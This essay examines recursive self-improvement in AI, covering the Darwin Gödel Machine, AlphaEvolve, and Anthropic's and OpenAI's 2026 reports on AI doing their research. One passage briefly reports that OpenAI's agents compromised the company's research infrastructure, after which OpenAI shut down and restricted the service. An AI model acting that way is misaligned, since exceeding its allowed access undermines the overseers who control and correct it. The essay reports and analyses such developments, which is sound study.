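Others agreed that AI would improve AI but expected the change to be gradual. Some AI would make research slightly faster before a later one made it ten times as fast, and people would see the early speedup in ordinary measures of progress. On this view, *k* could rise above 1 without anything dramatic happening at that moment.

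For years there was little self-improvement to measure. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a post from almost a decade after *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified no automatically designed machine-learning method in wide use. But it noted that AI tools were becoming good at programming and might soon help people write better AI tools.

### "Easy" and "hard" self-improvement

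As that began to happen, people used "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. The online discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* opens by distinguishing two of them. In "easy" self-improvement, AI becomes good enough at research to replace the people who develop it, and then builds better AI. In "hard" self-improvement, a system changes its own structure, not just its weights, while keeping the same memories and goals.

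For example, a model that wrote a better training program and used it to train a successor from scratch would be improving AI the easy way. The successor might know different things and have different goals. A model that replaced some of its layers with another kind of network while keeping everything it had learned would be doing it the hard way. The opening post calls the second example completely unrealistic and suggests that neural networks may be unable to do anything like it.

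The replies describe cases in between. A developer could add new weights to a trained network, set them to zero and continue training. At first the network behaves exactly as before, because the zero weights contribute nothing, but further training can put them to use. Another reply mentions Claude Code, a programming tool that writes most of the code used to improve it, and asks how much human involvement must shrink before this counts as the full process.

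LOGI's seed AI would have improved itself by replacing its parts while it was running. But LOGI's definition of strong self-improvement requires only that the improver become more intelligent, and the improver could be a series of models that each train the next. This easier kind of self-improvement is therefore strong if each model is better than the last at producing a successor.

The distinction matters more for goals. According to the opening post, hard self-improvement carries no danger of misalignment because the AI stays the same AI. This is true only because the definition excludes failed attempts. A real system that tried to rebuild itself might damage its goals without noticing, the problem Yudkowsky worried about in 2001.

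### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it, which is impractical for almost any real change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system improves a coding agent, which is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The system changes the code around the language model, such as its tools, its instructions and the steps it follows, but not the model itself.

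The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, and it could view or replace whole files. The system then repeated four steps:

1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, studied the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made the change in its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

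The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has about 0.05. Once the better agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice that of the weaker one. The rule keeps weaker agents in use because they may lead to better ones. On one test, the ancestors of the best agent twice fell in score before the line recovered.

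That test was SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real faults in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

These gains don't by themselves show that the agents became better at improving agents, because a fixed improver might have found the same changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes to later agents. In two other versions, they always used the best agent as the parent or kept only the latest working agent. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of the tasks.

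| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The comparison with the fixed improver is the most useful one for LOGI's question. Letting the improver improve added 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 10 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. A fixed improver achieved the rest. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every change. One likely reason is that later agents had better tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages, which make any code easier to edit, including their own.

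There is some evidence for this feedback, but not much. The Polyglot sample contained only 50 tasks, so scores of 38 and 28 per cent represent 19 and 14 solved tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent and varied little, but the comparison reports only one score for each alternative. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on all of Polyglot, its score fell from 38 to 30.7 per cent, probably in part because they had picked it for doing well on the sample. A two-week run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as a run with the fixed improver.

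Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the run, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5 per cent. But the best Polyglot agent, when given Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 36.8 per cent against 35.6 for the first agent. The researchers count this too as evidence that the improvements generalise, although the difference is about one point.

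By LOGI's definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine is strongly self-improving within narrow limits, because better agent code helps produce better agent code. The language model, the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the model that proposes changes all stay fixed. People choose the goal, a high score on a programming test. This resembles Baum's modules under a fixed auctioneer, except that here the unchanging part supplies most of the intelligence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model limits what their system can achieve, and leave retraining it to future work. They also don't know whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

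Other systems can change some of the parts that this one leaves alone. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure that makes their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That measure is closer to what strong self-improvement requires, since an agent can be good at fixing software without being good at producing better agents.

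### A system that speeds up its own training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has affected the training of the language models it depends on. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call it a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. A user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program. The user typically also provides an evaluator, a program that scores solutions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Gemini language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes.

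In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind reports that its system of that name found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This sped up an important routine in Gemini by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve therefore helped to train the family of models it runs on. The company also says the system cut the time needed to optimize such routines from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

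The 23 and 1 per cent figures imply that the routine accounted for about 5 per cent of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training would have become only about 5 per cent shorter. If the system found another 1 per cent saving every month, training time would fall by about 11 per cent in a year. That would be worth a great deal of money, but progress would accelerate only if the savings helped AlphaEvolve find larger savings or find them sooner.

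Faster training also doesn't make a model more intelligent unless the engineers use the time they save to train it further. Most of AlphaEvolve's other discoveries have even less effect on its own abilities. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. When the company tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it improved on the best known solution in about 20 per cent of cases. One of these results, a better arrangement of spheres in eleven dimensions, does not help AlphaEvolve make its next discovery. A scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power might help, but only if Google uses some of that power to build better models.

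People also decide what the system works on. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov says his team tries to find the critical pieces where a speed-up would help most. Stating a problem well can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

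AlphaEvolve's discoveries can help improve its own models from one generation to the next, but people choose the problems and decide when to train a new model. The improver is therefore the company together with its tools. This is a loop of the kind LOGI describes, but it passes through Google's engineers, and the measured gain is small. All the performance figures are the company's own. Still, an AI's discoveries had entered everyday use, which the earlier post on machine-learning evidence could not report.

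### AI at work in the laboratories

The companies that build leading models now describe a similar loop across much of their research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself* in early June 2026, and Axios reported on it then in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

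Both companies measured themselves, and they sometimes used AI models as judges.

| Company | Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of new code in its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Company records |
| Anthropic | New code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Company records |
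| Anthropic | Output with the Claude model Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times as much, the median of 130 answers | Employees' estimates |
| Anthropic | Claude's success on the most open-ended programming tasks | 76% in May 2026 | A Claude model's judgement |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time for each day of human work | 3.1 eight-hour days in August 2026 | Company records |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which people had to intervene | Over half | An AI classifier |

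None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic says that its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without measuring their quality. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days counts the time agents spend working, whether or not the work is useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

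Anthropic's survey comes closest to Yudkowsky's test of giving chip designers computers from another decade. Anthropic asked employees to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was a factor of four, a much larger effect than Yudkowsky expected from better computers. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Anthropic expects the true factor was somewhat lower. Individual output can also rise faster than the whole laboratory's progress if everyone has to wait for the same computers or for code review. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

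Anthropic's tests show that Claude is strong at speeding up code. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the result doesn't imply that a real training run would become 52 times as fast. But every model gets the same task, so the results are useful for comparing models.

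In another experiment, Claude-based agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 meant matching the strong model when it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 in a week. The agents reached 97 after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

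The agents did well when somebody had already decided what counted as success. Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses a direction. It took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked Claude models what they would have done, without showing them what came next. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

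In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before. The work as a whole would then go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half the time research takes, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the 26 per cent figure is a share of the work rather than of the time.

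OpenAI reports a similar division of labour. Agents write code, monitor training and fix faults, but very little of their output is high-level planning. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train or release a system. OpenAI's researchers run more experiments than before, but the company's computing power also grew, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

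They used that authority in July, after OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, it imposed further limits on its newest class of model, Astra. Over the following week, Astra's computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. So people could cut back work on one model while research as a whole continued at nearly the same level.

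OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown at about the same time.

### Checks from outside

Figures from the companies can't settle the question alone, because they choose what to publish and have a great deal of money at stake. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers and did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both.

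Two studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people may judge a rival version of their own work harshly, though they also know better than anyone what a good answer would look like. The result is consistent with Anthropic's account of its own models, which it describes as much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones matter.

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback in the loop as a whole was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's terms, this corresponds to a *k* below 1. AI can still make a laboratory considerably faster in this case, but the gains would run out without continued human effort and new computers.

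Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, says in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results. If it can't tell a good change from a bad one, self-improvement may stop after a single round. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid this difficulty because people gave them tests that a computer can score. Yang was about to join OpenAI when he gave the interview, so he had no obvious reason to play down the field's progress.

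Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more optimistic. He told Schlak that he saw about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. He believes solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refinement. His company has raised more than $650 million to develop such systems, so he knows the subject unusually well and has a strong financial interest in the outcome.

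### Where this falls on LOGI's scale

LOGI's scale for the division of work between programmers and an AI fits these reports well. Claude's 80 per cent share of Anthropic's code does not prove that development has passed the third, "strongly" programmer-dominated epoch, because the people who decide what the code should do may still contribute most of what makes the next model more intelligent.

But the scale treats the AI's skill at improving itself as roughly even across tasks, and today's systems are very uneven. Claude already outperforms skilled people at making a defined program faster, so it has passed the fourth epoch for that kind of improvement, but it depends almost entirely on people to choose a research direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine is uneven in another way. It makes all the changes to its agents without human help, but it can't change the language model, where most of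 its ability comes from.

In the autumn of 2026, AI development as a whole seems to be late in the third epoch. In the fourth, where development is only "weakly" programmer-dominated, AI systems would make the same kinds of improvement as their developers, but usually worse ones. Anthropic's test of research decisions may show the beginning of this, since the models had a better suggestion about one time in five even when the researcher had chosen well. However, a Claude model judged the suggestions, and choosing the next step in a session is much easier than choosing what to study for the next year.
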